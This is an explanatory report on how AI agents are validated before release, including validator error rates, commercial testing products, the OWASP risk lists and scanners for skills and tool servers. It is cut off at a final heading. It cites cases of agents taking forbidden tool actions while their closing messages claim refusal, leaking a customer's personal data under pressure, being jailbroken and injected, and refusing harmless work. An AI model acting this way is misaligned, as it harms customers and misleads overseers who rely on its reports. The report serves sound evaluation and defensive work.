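# Pre-deployment validation of AI agents and the evidence that validators catch unsafe behaviour

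## What a pre-deployment validator does and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model together with its instructions, tools, memory and permissions, set up to take actions as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to write software, handle customers' requests and operate computers. A pre-deployment validator is any tool or procedure that checks an agent before release and reports whether it is fit to deploy. Some validators inspect the agent's code and permissions. Others run it through simulated tasks or judge records of what it did. Any validator can make two kinds of error. It can pass an agent that will do something unsafe, or flag one that won't. How much a pass can be trusted depends on how often each error happens.

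### Why an agent is harder to test than a chatbot

A tester can check whether a chatbot is safe by reading its answers, but an agent also acts through tools, and a mistake there changes something outside the conversation. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes tools as the component through which an agent writes to databases, controls devices or performs transactions.

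Suppose an airline wants to release a customer-service agent that can look up and cancel reservations. Its written policy allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours or the airline cancelled the flight. This is a simplified version of a rule in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The benchmark's booking system does not enforce the rule, so if the agent calls the cancellation tool, the reservation is cancelled even if this breaks the policy. Cancelling outside the policy is a forbidden action, meaning one that the agent's written policy or permissions do not allow. If a customer who booked three days ago asks to cancel because her plans have changed, the agent has to refuse, and keep refusing if she gets angry. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which an agent does this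 through several rounds of complaint.

An agent can violate a policy without its text showing it. For example, it could tell the customer that the policy rules out a cancellation and cancel anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for this pattern in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models tools that reach sensitive records, tried to talk them into misuse, and compared each closing message with the tool calls before it. All six models sometimes refused in the closing message after attempting the forbidden action through a tool call. Even when the system prompt told the model to check authorisation before every call, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs. In a third of the runs a guard blocked forbidden calls, so some of the refusals may be reports of a blocked call or changes of course after the attempt. But a tester who read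 only the closing messages would have marked all 219 runs safe.

*SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where the user's instruction was harmless and the hazard appeared only on the screen. Its open-weight and flagship configurations caused the harm in 70.9 to 91.6% of these tasks without a reasoning step, and in 17.5 to 51.9% with one. When one sentence describing the hazard was added to the instruction, the rate for general models fell to between 1.1 and 22.0%. Proprietary models caused the harm far less often but also left much of the harmless work undone.

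An agent's results can also vary between runs of the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, the result changed between pass, partial credit and fail on 18 to 46% of tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that the share of configurations that finished in some runs but not in others ranged from 18% on one task to 72% on another. Some agents are more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop tasks five times each and got full credit every time on 40, never on 5, and in only some runs on the remaining 5. All these figures measure task completion, and unsafe acts may vary more or less.

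The arithmetic still applies to safety. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Likewise, an airline agent that makes a forbidden cancellation in one run out of four has about a 42% chance of completing three test runs without making one. Even an agent that gets consistent results may take different actions each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this separately, as trajectory consistency, and notes that varying action sequences complicate compliance auditing.

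### Five steps from policy to release decision

A validator's work divides into five steps, though real products often merge or skip some of them.

The first is to state what is forbidden. The validator turns the agent's policy, its permissions and any applicable law into rules that someone can check against an action. For the airline agent, one rule would be that calling the cancellation tool is a violation if the booking is more than 24 hours old and the airline has not cancelled the flight. Rules must cover omissions too. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking, so an otherwise permitted change breaks the policy if the agent skips that step. Few policies are as clear as a 24-hour limit. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people label 120 airline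 and retail conversations with the policy document in front of them. On the first pass, they agreed about whether the agent had complied in only 65% of cases.

Next the validator gathers evidence of what the agent can do and what it has done, using the agent's code, configuration and permissions and the records of any runs. Inspecting the airline agent would show that it has a tool that can cancel any reservation without checking the date. This establishes only that the agent could break the rule. Showing that it does requires a trajectory, which is the record of one run, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and the final state of the database. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ranks this evidence by how hard it is to falsify. The final state ranks above the tool calls because a call can fail. The agent's own words rank last and count only when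 they are themselves the violation, as when the agent discloses a password.

To get trajectories before the agent deals with real customers, the validator must create test situations. It turns the rules and the list of tools into cases that a computer can run. Feng and colleagues write a case as $\langle g, s_0, V_g \rangle$, where $g$ is the violation to look for, $s_0$ is the starting state and $V_g$ is a program that checks whether the violation happened. For the airline agent, $g$ is the cancellation of an ineligible reservation, $s_0$ is a database that holds a three-day-old booking, and $V_g$ checks afterwards whether that booking still exists. A simulated customer presses the agent to cancel it. The set also needs customers who *are* entitled to cancel, since otherwise an agent that refuses everybody gets a perfect score; Anthropic gives the same advice for tests in general. The set's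 coverage is how much of the range of possible unsafe behaviour it exercises. For example, a set in which every simulated customer is polite does not cover unsafe behaviour that only angry customers provoke.

The fourth step is to judge the results. The judge, which may be a set of coded checks or another language model, receives the trajectory and the rules from the first step and labels the run safe or unsafe. According to Anthropic, coded checks are cheap and reproducible but fail on valid behaviour that their designers did not expect, while model judges can handle open-ended behaviour but need calibration against people. One of Anthropic's models "failed" a τ²-bench booking task because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. The judge cannot determine whether an airline would call that a success, so the rules from the first step have to specify it.

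The last step uses the labels and counts to decide whether to deploy the agent, hold it back or deploy it with restrictions, for example with the cancellation tool removed. Someone has to choose the score threshold for this decision, and the threshold means little if nobody has examined the score. Im advises against deciding a release on a model judge's score alone unless someone has validated the judge.

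Monitoring after release uses much of the same technology as pre-deployment validation, but for a different purpose. The IMDA framework treats them as separate stages, with testing before deployment, then gradual rollout, logging and alerts that can stop an agent in the middle of a task. A monitor observes real customers and cancellations, while a validator has to use test situations to predict what will happen with people the agent has not met yet. Anthropic notes that pre-launch tests can create false confidence if they do not match real use, and that monitoring catches problems only once they have reached users.

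### The four outcomes of a check

Counting a validator's errors requires the correct label, safe or unsafe, for each run. These labels, called the ground truth, must be established without the validator under test. Each run then falls into one of four groups. The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 recorded runs of the airline agent.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Truly unsafe** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
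| **Truly safe** | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| **Total** | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of truly unsafe runs that the validator flags, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of truly safe runs that it flags, 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are truly unsafe, 40 of 58, or 69%. Precision uses both rows of the table, while recall and the false-positive rate each use one, so precision drops as unsafe runs become rarer even if the validator stays the same.

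The 60 runs in the upper right are the dangerous ones, where the agent cancelled a reservation it should have left alone and the validator allowed the cancellation. The 18 false alarms take up staff time, and people stop reading alarms if many are false. The number of false alarms can depend on whether the request or the action is labelled. Cartagena and Teixeira ran their rules over 3,887 runs with legitimate requests and got 147 alarms, a false-positive rate of 3.8%. In one of the runs that raised an alarm, the user had asked only about a single logging setting, but the model, DeepSeek V3.2, requested the entire configuration. They count this as a false alarm because the request was legitimate. Someone who labelled the action might well call the alarm correct.

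"Safe and passed" results can also mislead. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) argues that a harmless outcome may show only that the agent was unable to act at the decisive moment. For example, an airline agent that cannot use the cancellation tool will never make a forbidden cancellation. Cartagena and Teixeira's results include a similar case. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21 to 33% for the other five models, but it made no tool call at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, the rate of avoiding forbidden calls ranged only from 11 to 24% across the six models.

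### Agreement corrected for chance

Developers often report plain agreement, the share of all runs on which the validator's label matches the ground truth. Agreement can be high even when a validator misses most violations, because most runs are safe. In the table, the validator misses 60% of the violations, but agreement is still 92.2% (922 of 1,000 runs). A validator that passed every run would score 90%.

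Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of runs on which the two labels match, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by luck alone, given how often each side uses each label. The validator flags 5.8% of runs and 10% are truly unsafe, so by chance both labels would be "unsafe" in 0.058 × 0.10 of cases and "safe" in 0.942 × 0.90, for a total of 0.854. Kappa is then (0.922 − 0.854) / (1 − 0.854), or about 0.47. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the validator that passes everything.

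The correction for chance is also large in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges with human labels on three sets of chatbot answers. On the best-known set, an agreement of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. However, kappa can stay low while agreement is high if both sides use one label most of the time. After Im's two annotators met to align their criteria and relabelled policy compliance, their raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but their kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306 because both chose "compliant" more often. It makes sense to publish the four counts, since readers can compute any of these measures from them.

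### The same answer twice, and the right answer

A validator is reliable if it gives the same answer each time it judges the same evidence, and valid if that answer is right. Reliability is much easier to demonstrate because testing it doesn't require ground truth.

A judge can be consistent without being correct. Norman and colleagues give the example of a judge that compares two answers and always prefers the one in position A, so its verdicts are perfectly repeatable but don't depend on what the answers say. Two of the judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on repeatability while strongly preferring one position. Im found a similar gap in agent runs, using a model judge that assessed 2,160 customer-service conversations twice. The judge repeated its verdict in 98.2% of them but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%, and it passed at least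 one run in which the agent had actually made a forbidden cancellation. The benchmark's scoring matched human labels of whether the agent had handled the task correctly in an estimated 82% of cases, compared with 58% for the judge, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the judge's errors, though the benchmark makes some too.

Fixed rules are perfectly reliable on a stored record, but they can still miss many faults. Im also tried a check that compared just two facts, whether the task called for a database change and whether one took place. It caught all 11 runs in which the human labels confirmed a forbidden change, but only 24 of the 53 runs in which the annotators had found some wrong decision about changing data. In most of the others, the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time, which the check could not detect because it tested only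 whether a change happened. Its recall is therefore 100% or 45%, depending on which faults one counts.

A validator can therefore find many faults and still miss most of them. The one in the table would give the airline a list of 40 genuine violations, and more than two thirds of its alarms would be justified. Yet 60 violations remain among the 942 passed runs, so a passed run has a 6.4% chance of being unsafe, against 10% for an unchecked run. The airline could not tell this from the list of 40, which gives only the numerator of recall. The denominator includes the faults that the validator missed, so it has to come from another source, such as human labels or faults that a tester planted beforehand. Even then, the measured recall applies only to the situations somebody thought to test.

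## What validation products claim to test and what proof they publish

Several companies launched products in 2026 to validate AI agents before deployment. Most public information about these products comes from the companies' own announcements, documentation and sales pages. The companies make four kinds of claims about an agent that passes: it matches its permitted role, resists hostile input, follows business policy, or is ready for release. Many make more than one of these claims for the same product. Before trusting a pass, a buyer such as an airline would want to know the validator's recall and false-positive rate.

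### What the makers claim

In June, the security company Exabeam (2026) released Praxen, an open-source tool whose central claim concerns the agent's permitted role. The user writes a "remit", which sets out what the agent may do, what it may access and where it must stop. Praxen compares the remit with the agent's code, permissions, configuration and any logs, and reports where they differ. The project's home page, *Make sure your agent does its job*, lists exposed credentials, missing rate limits and unauthorised tools among the problems Praxen "catches". For the airline agent, Praxen might report that the remit restricts cancellations but the cancellation tool accepts any booking.

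In November, BotGauge launched a red-teaming platform, which deliberately attacks an agent to find its weaknesses (BotGauge, 2026). It has more than 200 attack strategies. Some use prompt injection, in which text given to the agent tries to override its instructions, and others manipulate the agent over several turns of conversation. When an attack works, the platform records the prompts and tool calls that led to the failure and adds a test for that attack to every later release. Microsoft says its AI Red Teaming Agent also simulates attacks on agents before deployment.

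An agent can also break business policy with no attacker involved, as when the airline agent gives in to an honest customer who is upset. Plurai says its simulation product finds violations like this. According to Foroudian's profile on the site Dynamic Business, *Plurai Simulation for AI agent testing* (2026), the product builds a copy of the agent from its source code, policies and knowledge, and runs it through conversations with simulated users and tools. Its reports cover policy violations, invented facts and failed workflows, and identify the code responsible. The product's listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software store, advertises "thousands of realistic scenarios". Microsoft's open-source project ASSERT turns a written policy or product requirement into tests that a computer can run.

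Readiness for release is the broadest of the four claims, and it usually comes with a score or a report. Praxen gives an agent a "maturity score" from 0 to 5, and Microsoft promises "readiness reports". TestMu AI (2026), formerly LambdaTest, built its Agent Assurance product to answer the question "is this agent safe to ship?" The product infers what an agent does from its code, generates ordinary and hostile tests, and runs the agent on them. It then checks which files changed and which tools the agent called, instead of relying on the agent's own account. Each criterion gets a verdict of pass, fail or unable to verify, and a development team can use the results to block a release. In August, the part for agents that act on systems was still in early access.

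AI laboratories make a related claim when they release a model, in a system card that describes their tests of the model and their reasons for releasing it. They typically test the model itself, sometimes with tools they chose, for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and unwanted behaviour such as deception. The airline's agent adds its own instructions, policy and cancellation tool, so a system card cannot show whether that agent will respect the 24-hour limit. Laboratories have checked some of their methods against known answers. For example, they have run auditing agents (language models that search another model for problems) on models with planted faults. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is meant to forecast how a model will behave after release.

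### Published error rates

A search for published recall, false-positive rates and outside tests found none for any of the four commercial makers' products.

| Product | Inputs | Claimed findings | Recall, false-positive rate or outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Praxen** (Exabeam) | Remit; code, configuration, deployment files and logs | Gaps between the remit and the agent; exposed credentials; missing controls; maturity score | None found |
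| **Agent Assurance** (TestMu AI) | Codebase and a way to start the agent | Failures in ordinary and hostile tests; criteria it could not verify | None found |
| **Red-teaming platform** (BotGauge) | Connection to the agent; built-in or custom attacks | Successful attacks and their causes; goal completion, accuracy and policy adherence | None found |
| **Simulation** (Plurai) | Code, policies and knowledge; real or mock tools | Policy violations, invented facts and failed workflows | None found for the product; accuracy figures for a related judge |

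The accuracy figures come from *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), a paper by two Plurai researchers. They fine-tuned small language models to judge whether a text breaks one particular policy, using only training examples that other models had generated and checked. They tested the judges on human-curated cases for four policies. Their best judge scored 0.96 on a rule about repeated messages, 0.87 on a privacy rule, 0.93 on instructions for research plans and 0.89 on healthcare rules.

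Accuracy here measures agreement with the correct labels, so it doesn't determine recall, the share of violations the judge catches. The privacy test had 112 cases, so an accuracy of 0.87 means about 15 errors. If half the cases were violations, recall could range from 73%, if all 15 errors were misses, to 100%, if all were false alarms. Accuracy also depends on the source of the test cases. The same judge scored 0.98 for privacy and 0.99 for healthcare on cases that Mazza and Levi generated by a method similar to the one for their training data and that a person then verified. A maker that tests its judge only on cases it generated itself may therefore overstate the judge's accuracy.

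Knowing the judge's recall would not be enough to calculate the whole product's recall, because the simulation has to provoke a violation before the judge can flag it. If the simulated customers provoke half of the violations an agent is capable of, and the judge flags 90% of those, the product catches only 45% of the total. *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025), an earlier paper from Plurai, describes how to build test conversations from a company's policies, and reports that models' success rates in them track their success rates on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. This is some evidence that the simulated conversations are about as demanding as the benchmark's, but it doesn't show what share of an agent's possible violations they provoke.

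### The OWASP lists

Makers often describe what their products test by citing two lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. One ranks the ten main security risks of applications built on language models, and the other covers agents. Confident AI, for instance, advertises that its red-teaming product covers both "out of the box".

OWASP published the current list for language-model applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

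1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, or uncontrolled use that runs up costs or disrupts a service
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the databases that some applications search for relevant text
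10. Improper output handling

OWASP's ranking mostly reflects expert opinion. Cyber Security News reports that OWASP gave a vote among practitioners about 75% of the weight and incident data about 25%. The data came from 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but buyers still can't use the ranking to judge how often each kind of failure happens.

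*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), introduced in December 2025, lists ten risks. Several involve an attacker, who may hijack the agent's goal, poison its memory, forge messages between agents or tamper with the tools and components it depends on. In others, the agent may misuse a legitimate tool, run unexpected code or act with privileges it should not have. The list also covers errors that cascade through connected systems, people who approve harmful actions because the agent's explanation sounds convincing, and "rogue" agents that act against their purpose. It links most of the ten risks to real incidents, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data.

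Some of the people who wrote the lists also sell products. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors to the agent list, including security vendors. An expert board with members from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST reviewed it. Steve Wilson, who founded the list for language-model applications and sits on the OWASP (2026) project's board, is also Exabeam's chief AI officer. These ties don't make the categories wrong, but an Exabeam tool does not pass an outside test by sorting its findings into them.

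Sorting findings into categories shows what kinds of problem a validator looked for and found, but not how many it missed, because a category on either list covers many different faults. Praxen's developers ran it on twelve agents and counted the findings by OWASP category, using the 2025 edition of the language-model list. Of 107 findings, 23 fell under excessive agency and 20 under tool misuse. Those 20 could be nearly all of the tool-misuse faults in the twelve agents or a small fraction of them. For example, if Praxen found that the airline agent could issue refunds of any size but overlooked the cancellation tool, the report would still show a finding under tool misuse.

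Empty categories are also hard to interpret. The same count has no findings under data and model poisoning or under vector and embedding weaknesses, which the developers say their twelve-agent suite "does not currently exercise". According to Praxen's *Specification*, a report on a single agent marks an empty category "No findings". This can mean that the agent has no such fault, that Praxen had no relevant evidence to examine, or that Praxen missed the fault. A buyer can still use the lists as questions to ask about a product. If it never tries to poison an agent's memory, the buyer knows to test that some other way.

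### What each type of evidence supports

BotGauge's 200 attack strategies and Plurai's thousands of scenarios indicate how much each product tries, but far fewer may be useful for testing a particular agent. An attack on memory tests nothing if the agent has no memory, and ten rewordings of one trick may add little to the original. A persistent human attacker can also try things outside any fixed set. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a month-long exercise with 50 agents built on models from 10 laboratories. Red-teamers made more than 2 million attempts to get the agents to break over 100 policies, and they succeeded against every agent. Nobody has shown how those agents would have done against BotGauge's attacks, but the result makes it risky to treat passing a fixed set of attacks as proof that an agent can resist others.

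Some makers are cautious about their own scores. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, calls its red-teaming feature experimental and advises users to treat absolute numbers as "directional" because scores may change between versions.

Customer testimony can show that a customer found a product useful. In Exabeam's announcement, the chief executive of Medigram says that Praxen gave her company "a precise engineering roadmap". This supports the claim that Praxen's findings were clear enough to act on, but it can't show what Praxen missed, because she wouldn't know about faults that neither she nor the tool had found. SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam launches Praxen, an open-source tool to verify AI agent behavior* (2026) repeats the testimonial and mentions no outside test. Some testimony isn't about detection at all, such as a customer quote on Confident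 AI's site praising an 80% cut in the cost of running language models.

Sample reports let a buyer see how specific the findings are and check them against the agent's code. Praxen's developers publish reports on two deliberately vulnerable agents, including FinBot, an invoice processor from an OWASP security contest. A good report on FinBot shows that Praxen can find serious faults in an agent designed to contain them, which is probably easier than finding subtle faults in a carefully built one.

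Deliberate faults could also provide the known total needed to measure recall, and Praxen's test suite partly does this. For each of the twelve agents, the developers list problems that a run should find. On FinBot these include unprotected administrator functions and invoice descriptions that can carry instructions to the model. Before releasing a new version, the developers compare its findings with those of earlier runs and investigate if a critical theme has disappeared. This is a sensible way to catch a version that has become worse. But the developers wrote the expected findings and take the baseline from Praxen's output, so a fault that they and every version have overlooked would not count as a miss.

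The suite does not yield a false-positive rate either, because no independent reviewer has labelled each finding as correct or incorrect. It does include agents with working safeguards, and the developers treat a very low score for one of these as a sign that Praxen is too harsh. Praxen's *Challenging and Revising Findings* explains that the tool reports even likely false positives, with a confidence label, and leaves users to filter them out.

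Agent Assurance also reports how many criteria it could not check, which is a less common kind of evidence. If it tests 100 criteria, and 72 pass, 8 fail and 20 lack the evidence for a verdict, it reports a pass rate of 90% (72 of 80) and lists the other 20 separately as the "assurance gap". This is more informative than a pass rate alone, but TestMu AI overstates it by calling the gap the size of the product's "own blind spot". The gap omits tests that the product never generated and violations that it wrongly passed. For example, if the airline keeps its 24-hour rule in a document outside the codebase, Agent Assurance may never generate a test for it, and the gap would not grow.

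### The case for using a validator with unknown recall

The makers' best argument is that finding even one serious fault before release can justify a test. Provar, a software-testing company, gives an example from its product TrustAI. A simulated caller with a disputed charge pressed a customer-service agent to skip its identity check, and the agent gave the unverified caller a customer's email address, phone number, home address and date of birth. According to Provar, nobody had planted the fault or written a test for it, and the judge flagged it before any real customer was involved. Nearly half of the full set of scenarios failed, though that proportion depends on how difficult Provar made them.

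A company can act on a finding like this if it knows only that the finding is correct. It can read the transcript, repair the identity check and replay the call. If it keeps the call as a permanent test, as BotGauge's platform does with successful attacks, it will also notice if a later change brings the fault back. The cost can be low, since Praxen is open source and Plurai lets engineers start for free. Even a validator that finds only one in ten serious faults makes the agent safer, provided the company fixes what it finds.

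The argument is weaker as a reason to release the agent. Fixing the leak removes one fault from an unknown number, and a clean second run could mean that no serious faults remain or that the validator cannot find them. A company that skips a human review or gives the agent wider permissions because of the clean run could end up with more risk than if it had never run the validator.

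## Checking an agent's code, permissions and records without running it

A validator can inspect an agent's code, settings and past records without running the agent. Praxen checks a whole agent this way. Other tools, usually called scanners, check the components an agent depends on, such as skills (add-on packages of instructions and code) and tool servers (programs that offer tools to an agent). Praxen's developers have published how much its results vary from run to run, but not its recall. Researchers have tested several scanners on labelled skills, and recall ranged from 0 to 91%.

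### How Praxen compares an agent with its remit

Praxen is itself a skill that runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its detection method is a set of written instructions and reference notes for a language model, with no coded rules. The developers argue that fixed rules can't recognise a file that "quietly expands the agent's reach" beyond its remit, because that requires reading both the file and the agent's stated remit and judging whether they match. In version 0.7.8, the latest in the Praxen changelog, an analysis has five stages.

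The check starts with the user's remit for the agent, which states its tasks and limits, whom it may deal with and which actions need human approval. Each rule should be specific enough to check against code, as the airline's 24-hour rule for cancellations is. The developers warn that a remit with vague instructions such as "Handle tasks as directed" produces low-confidence findings throughout.

Mistakes in the remit carry over into the report. Praxen can help draft a remit, and earlier versions sometimes added prohibitions that were not in the agent's documentation. According to the Praxen changelog, these errors in the remit led to false Critical findings, the most severe kind.

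The user then gives Praxen evidence about the agent. Source code, tool definitions, permissions and settings show what the agent can do. A live deployment adds memory files and logs, and chat transcripts or emails show how the agent has behaved. Praxen also accepts documents about the organisation's practices, such as red-team reports. If Praxen gets only code, it lowers its confidence in the ratings that depend on behaviour, because it cannot observe any. Praxen doesn't change the agent's files, and its reports stay on the user's machine. However, the coding agent that runs Praxen may still communicate with its model provider, according to Exabeam's *Open source security for an increasingly agentic world*.

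Next, the language model gives each rule in the remit one of five statuses: verified, gap, partial, vague, or enforcement not possible. The last is for rules that the evidence cannot settle. For the airline agent, the 24-hour rule would be a gap if no code checked the booking date, even if the agent's prompt stated the rule. Praxen's test suite includes a real agent with this weakness. It answers questions from a database, and its prompt forbids changing the data, but no code enforces the ban. The Praxen developers expect every analysis of this agent to report the weakness.

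The fourth stage is the list of findings, each of which quotes the rule at issue, cites a file and usually a line, rates the severity from Informational to Critical, and recommends a fix. Some of the findings that the developers expect show what inspection does well. In Devika, an agent that writes software, the two files that should confine its code to a sandbox are empty. Another program in the suite generates safety settings for four coding agents but leaves out the advertised safeguards for one of them. An example customer-service agent from OpenAI uses none of the guardrails in its own toolkit and makes up a flight number with a random-number function. Someone reading the code can see these faults directly, while a tester who only talks to the agent might need many conversations to notice them.

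In the last stage, fixed scripts turn the model's notes into a data file and a report with the same layout every time. The scripts also do the arithmetic, which the model did until an analysis gave an overall score of 1.85 when its ratings added up to 1.75. The arithmetic has been dependable since version 0.7.4, but the ratings are still the model's judgements.

### The maturity score

Praxen's overall score combines six ratings from 0 ("absent") to 5 ("exemplary"). One rating, which Praxen calls "zero trust", covers whether the agent's builders validate inputs, filter outputs and restrict the running of code. It has a weight of 0.25. The other five have a weight of 0.15 each:

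$$S = 0.25z + 0.15(d + k + s + r + m)$$

Here $z$ is the agent's rating for zero trust, $d$ for how well its scope is limited, $k$ for the vetting of its information sources, $s$ for its supply chain, $r$ for adversarial testing and $m$ for monitoring. An agent rated 1 for zero trust and 2, 1, 3, 0 and 1 for the others scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 7 = 1.30, which Praxen labels "ad hoc".

Agents with different ratings can have the same total score. In Praxen's published results, Sweep, an agent that turns GitHub issues into code, also has 1 for zero trust and a total of 1.30, but its other ratings are 2, 1, 2, 0 and 2. It has a weaker supply chain than the invented example and better monitoring. Anyone deciding what to fix therefore needs the six ratings rather than the total.

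The score also mixes the agent's permissions with its developers' working practices. If the airline started keeping thorough logs, the monitoring rating might rise from 1 to 3 and the total from 1.30 to 1.60, but the cancellation tool would accept the same bookings as before. Good logs help people notice forbidden cancellations after release, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the agent makes fewer of them.

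### How much the results vary

Two runs of Praxen on the same agent, with the same remit and evidence, usually differ a little. According to Praxen's *Understanding Run-to-Run Variability*, the score typically stays within 0.3 of its centre, with occasional swings of up to 0.5. The number of findings at each severity level can shift by 2 or 3. Most of the variation comes from borderline judgements, such as whether to score a weak safeguard 0 or 1.

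The developers based these estimates partly on the baselines they use to check new versions. They produced the current baselines by using Claude Opus 4.8 to analyse each of twelve test agents three times. The standard deviation of the score was 0.15 or less for ten agents, one of which scored 2.15 every time. OpenAI's customer-service example varied most, with scores of 1.60, 1.05 and 1.20.

Even a small difference between runs can affect a release decision. Hermes, an assistant with a desktop application, scored 2.75, 3.15 and 3.15 in three runs. Praxen's developers report that all three found the same faults. The scores differed because one run rated a known weakness in how Hermes isolates commands as Critical and the others rated it as High. A company with a threshold of 3.0 would have held Hermes back after one run and released it after either of the others. When a release depends on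 the score, the developers recommend doing at least three runs and using the median.

Changing the language model can change an agent's score more than repeating the run does. The previous baselines used Claude Opus 4.7 with the same Praxen instructions. Under Opus 4.8, the average score of the eleven agents in both sets of baselines rose by 0.22, and the score of Aider, a programming assistant, rose by 0.70. The older scores came from single runs, so part of each change may be noise, but Aider's three new scores were all between 2.00 and 2.15. The developers concluded that the new model had rated Aider's maturity differently, and they raised Aider's expected range from 1.1–1.8 to 1.8–2.4.

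The baselines are Praxen's own output, with no outside labels, so the developers had no independent way to tell whether Aider's old or new rating was better. They adjusted the baseline to fit the tool. They also report that the newer model corrected several of the older model's errors, which means the earlier baselines contained mistakes.

### Why stable findings do not establish recall

The main findings are more stable than the score. No Critical theme disappeared in any of the 36 baseline runs. Repeated runs cannot support the claim on Praxen's variability page that "If a finding is real, it shows up every time," because a real fault that Praxen always misses never appears in the record. The same page also contradicts this claim by advising users to look closely at a Critical finding that appears in only one run of three, since it is often real.

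Running Praxen repeatedly helps with faults that it finds some of the time. If each run has a probability $p$ of finding a fault, and the runs are independent, three runs find it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^3$. This is 87.5% when $p = 0.5$, but when $p = 0$, no number of runs will find the fault. Three runs with the same model, instructions and files will tend to miss the same faults.

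Sweep's baseline, for example, covers only some of the program's folders, and its three scores of 1.45, 1.30 and 1.30 agree well. But Sweep's worst faults are in other folders, including the part that receives messages from outside. When the Praxen developers include those folders, Praxen reports seven or more Critical findings instead of about four, and the score falls to about 0.9. They advise keeping the same scope from one release to the next, which makes comparisons easier but also means that every baseline run misses the same serious faults. The developers know about these faults because they have looked at the other folders, but a company that analyses its own agent may not know which folder it left out.

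Praxen can also lose early findings when it analyses a large project, because the coding agent may run out of room in its context and summarise its earlier work to continue. Praxen's specification calls this "a silent failure" because the report still looks complete. Praxen now saves a draft during the analysis so that it can recover lost findings, and the developers recommend analysing very large projects in parts.

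Estimating the missing faults from the overlap between Praxen's runs will usually give too low a number, so it cannot replace an independent list of faults. Biologists use this method to estimate an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some of the animals and then catching a second sample. If two runs each find ten faults, and they are the same ten, the standard estimate is 10 × 10 / 10 = 10 faults in total, so none would be missing. But the method assumes that catching an animal once doesn't predict catching it again, whereas some faults are much easier for Praxen to find than others, so both runs tend to find the same ones.

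### How scanners check skills and tool servers

A company rarely writes every part of its agent. Other people may write the agent's skills, each of which has a main file of plain-language instructions and may include scripts. Once a user installs a skill, the skill's author can influence how the agent uses its tools. Many people share skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, through a public registry called ClawHub. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the registry grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in the 91 days to 22 June 2026. About 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, so visible human review was rare and automatic scanners had to do much of the checking.

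Scanners use three main methods, and many products combine them. Pattern matching searches the files for suspicious text or code, such as a password written in plain text or a command that downloads a program and runs it. It takes little computing power and gives the same result every time. But many legitimate skills also download software or use passwords, and a match alone doesn't show why a skill does so.

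Malware lookup compares the files with what security companies already know. VirusTotal, the best-known service, collects results from about 70 antivirus engines and data on the reputation of web addresses. It is good at recognising known malicious programs but is little help with a skill whose only problem is a plain-English instruction that gives the agent more authority than it needs.

Some scanners use a language model to compare a skill's instructions with its stated purpose. SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, combines this review with pattern matching. Its warnings concern risk more than malice. It gave a risk score of 100 to a skill on the ClawHub registry that openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files through an existing login. ClawHub rated the same skill clean because its behaviour matched its stated purpose. Both results are defensible, since users should know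 about the access and may still want the skill.

The same methods apply to tool servers, which often connect to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A scanner has to check both the server's code and its tool descriptions, because the agent reads the descriptions and may treat them as instructions. A server may also change after the check. One of Praxen's test agents has a tool server that starts without a fixed version number, which Praxen should report because the next start could bring in code or descriptions that nobody has scanned.

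### Agreement between scanners

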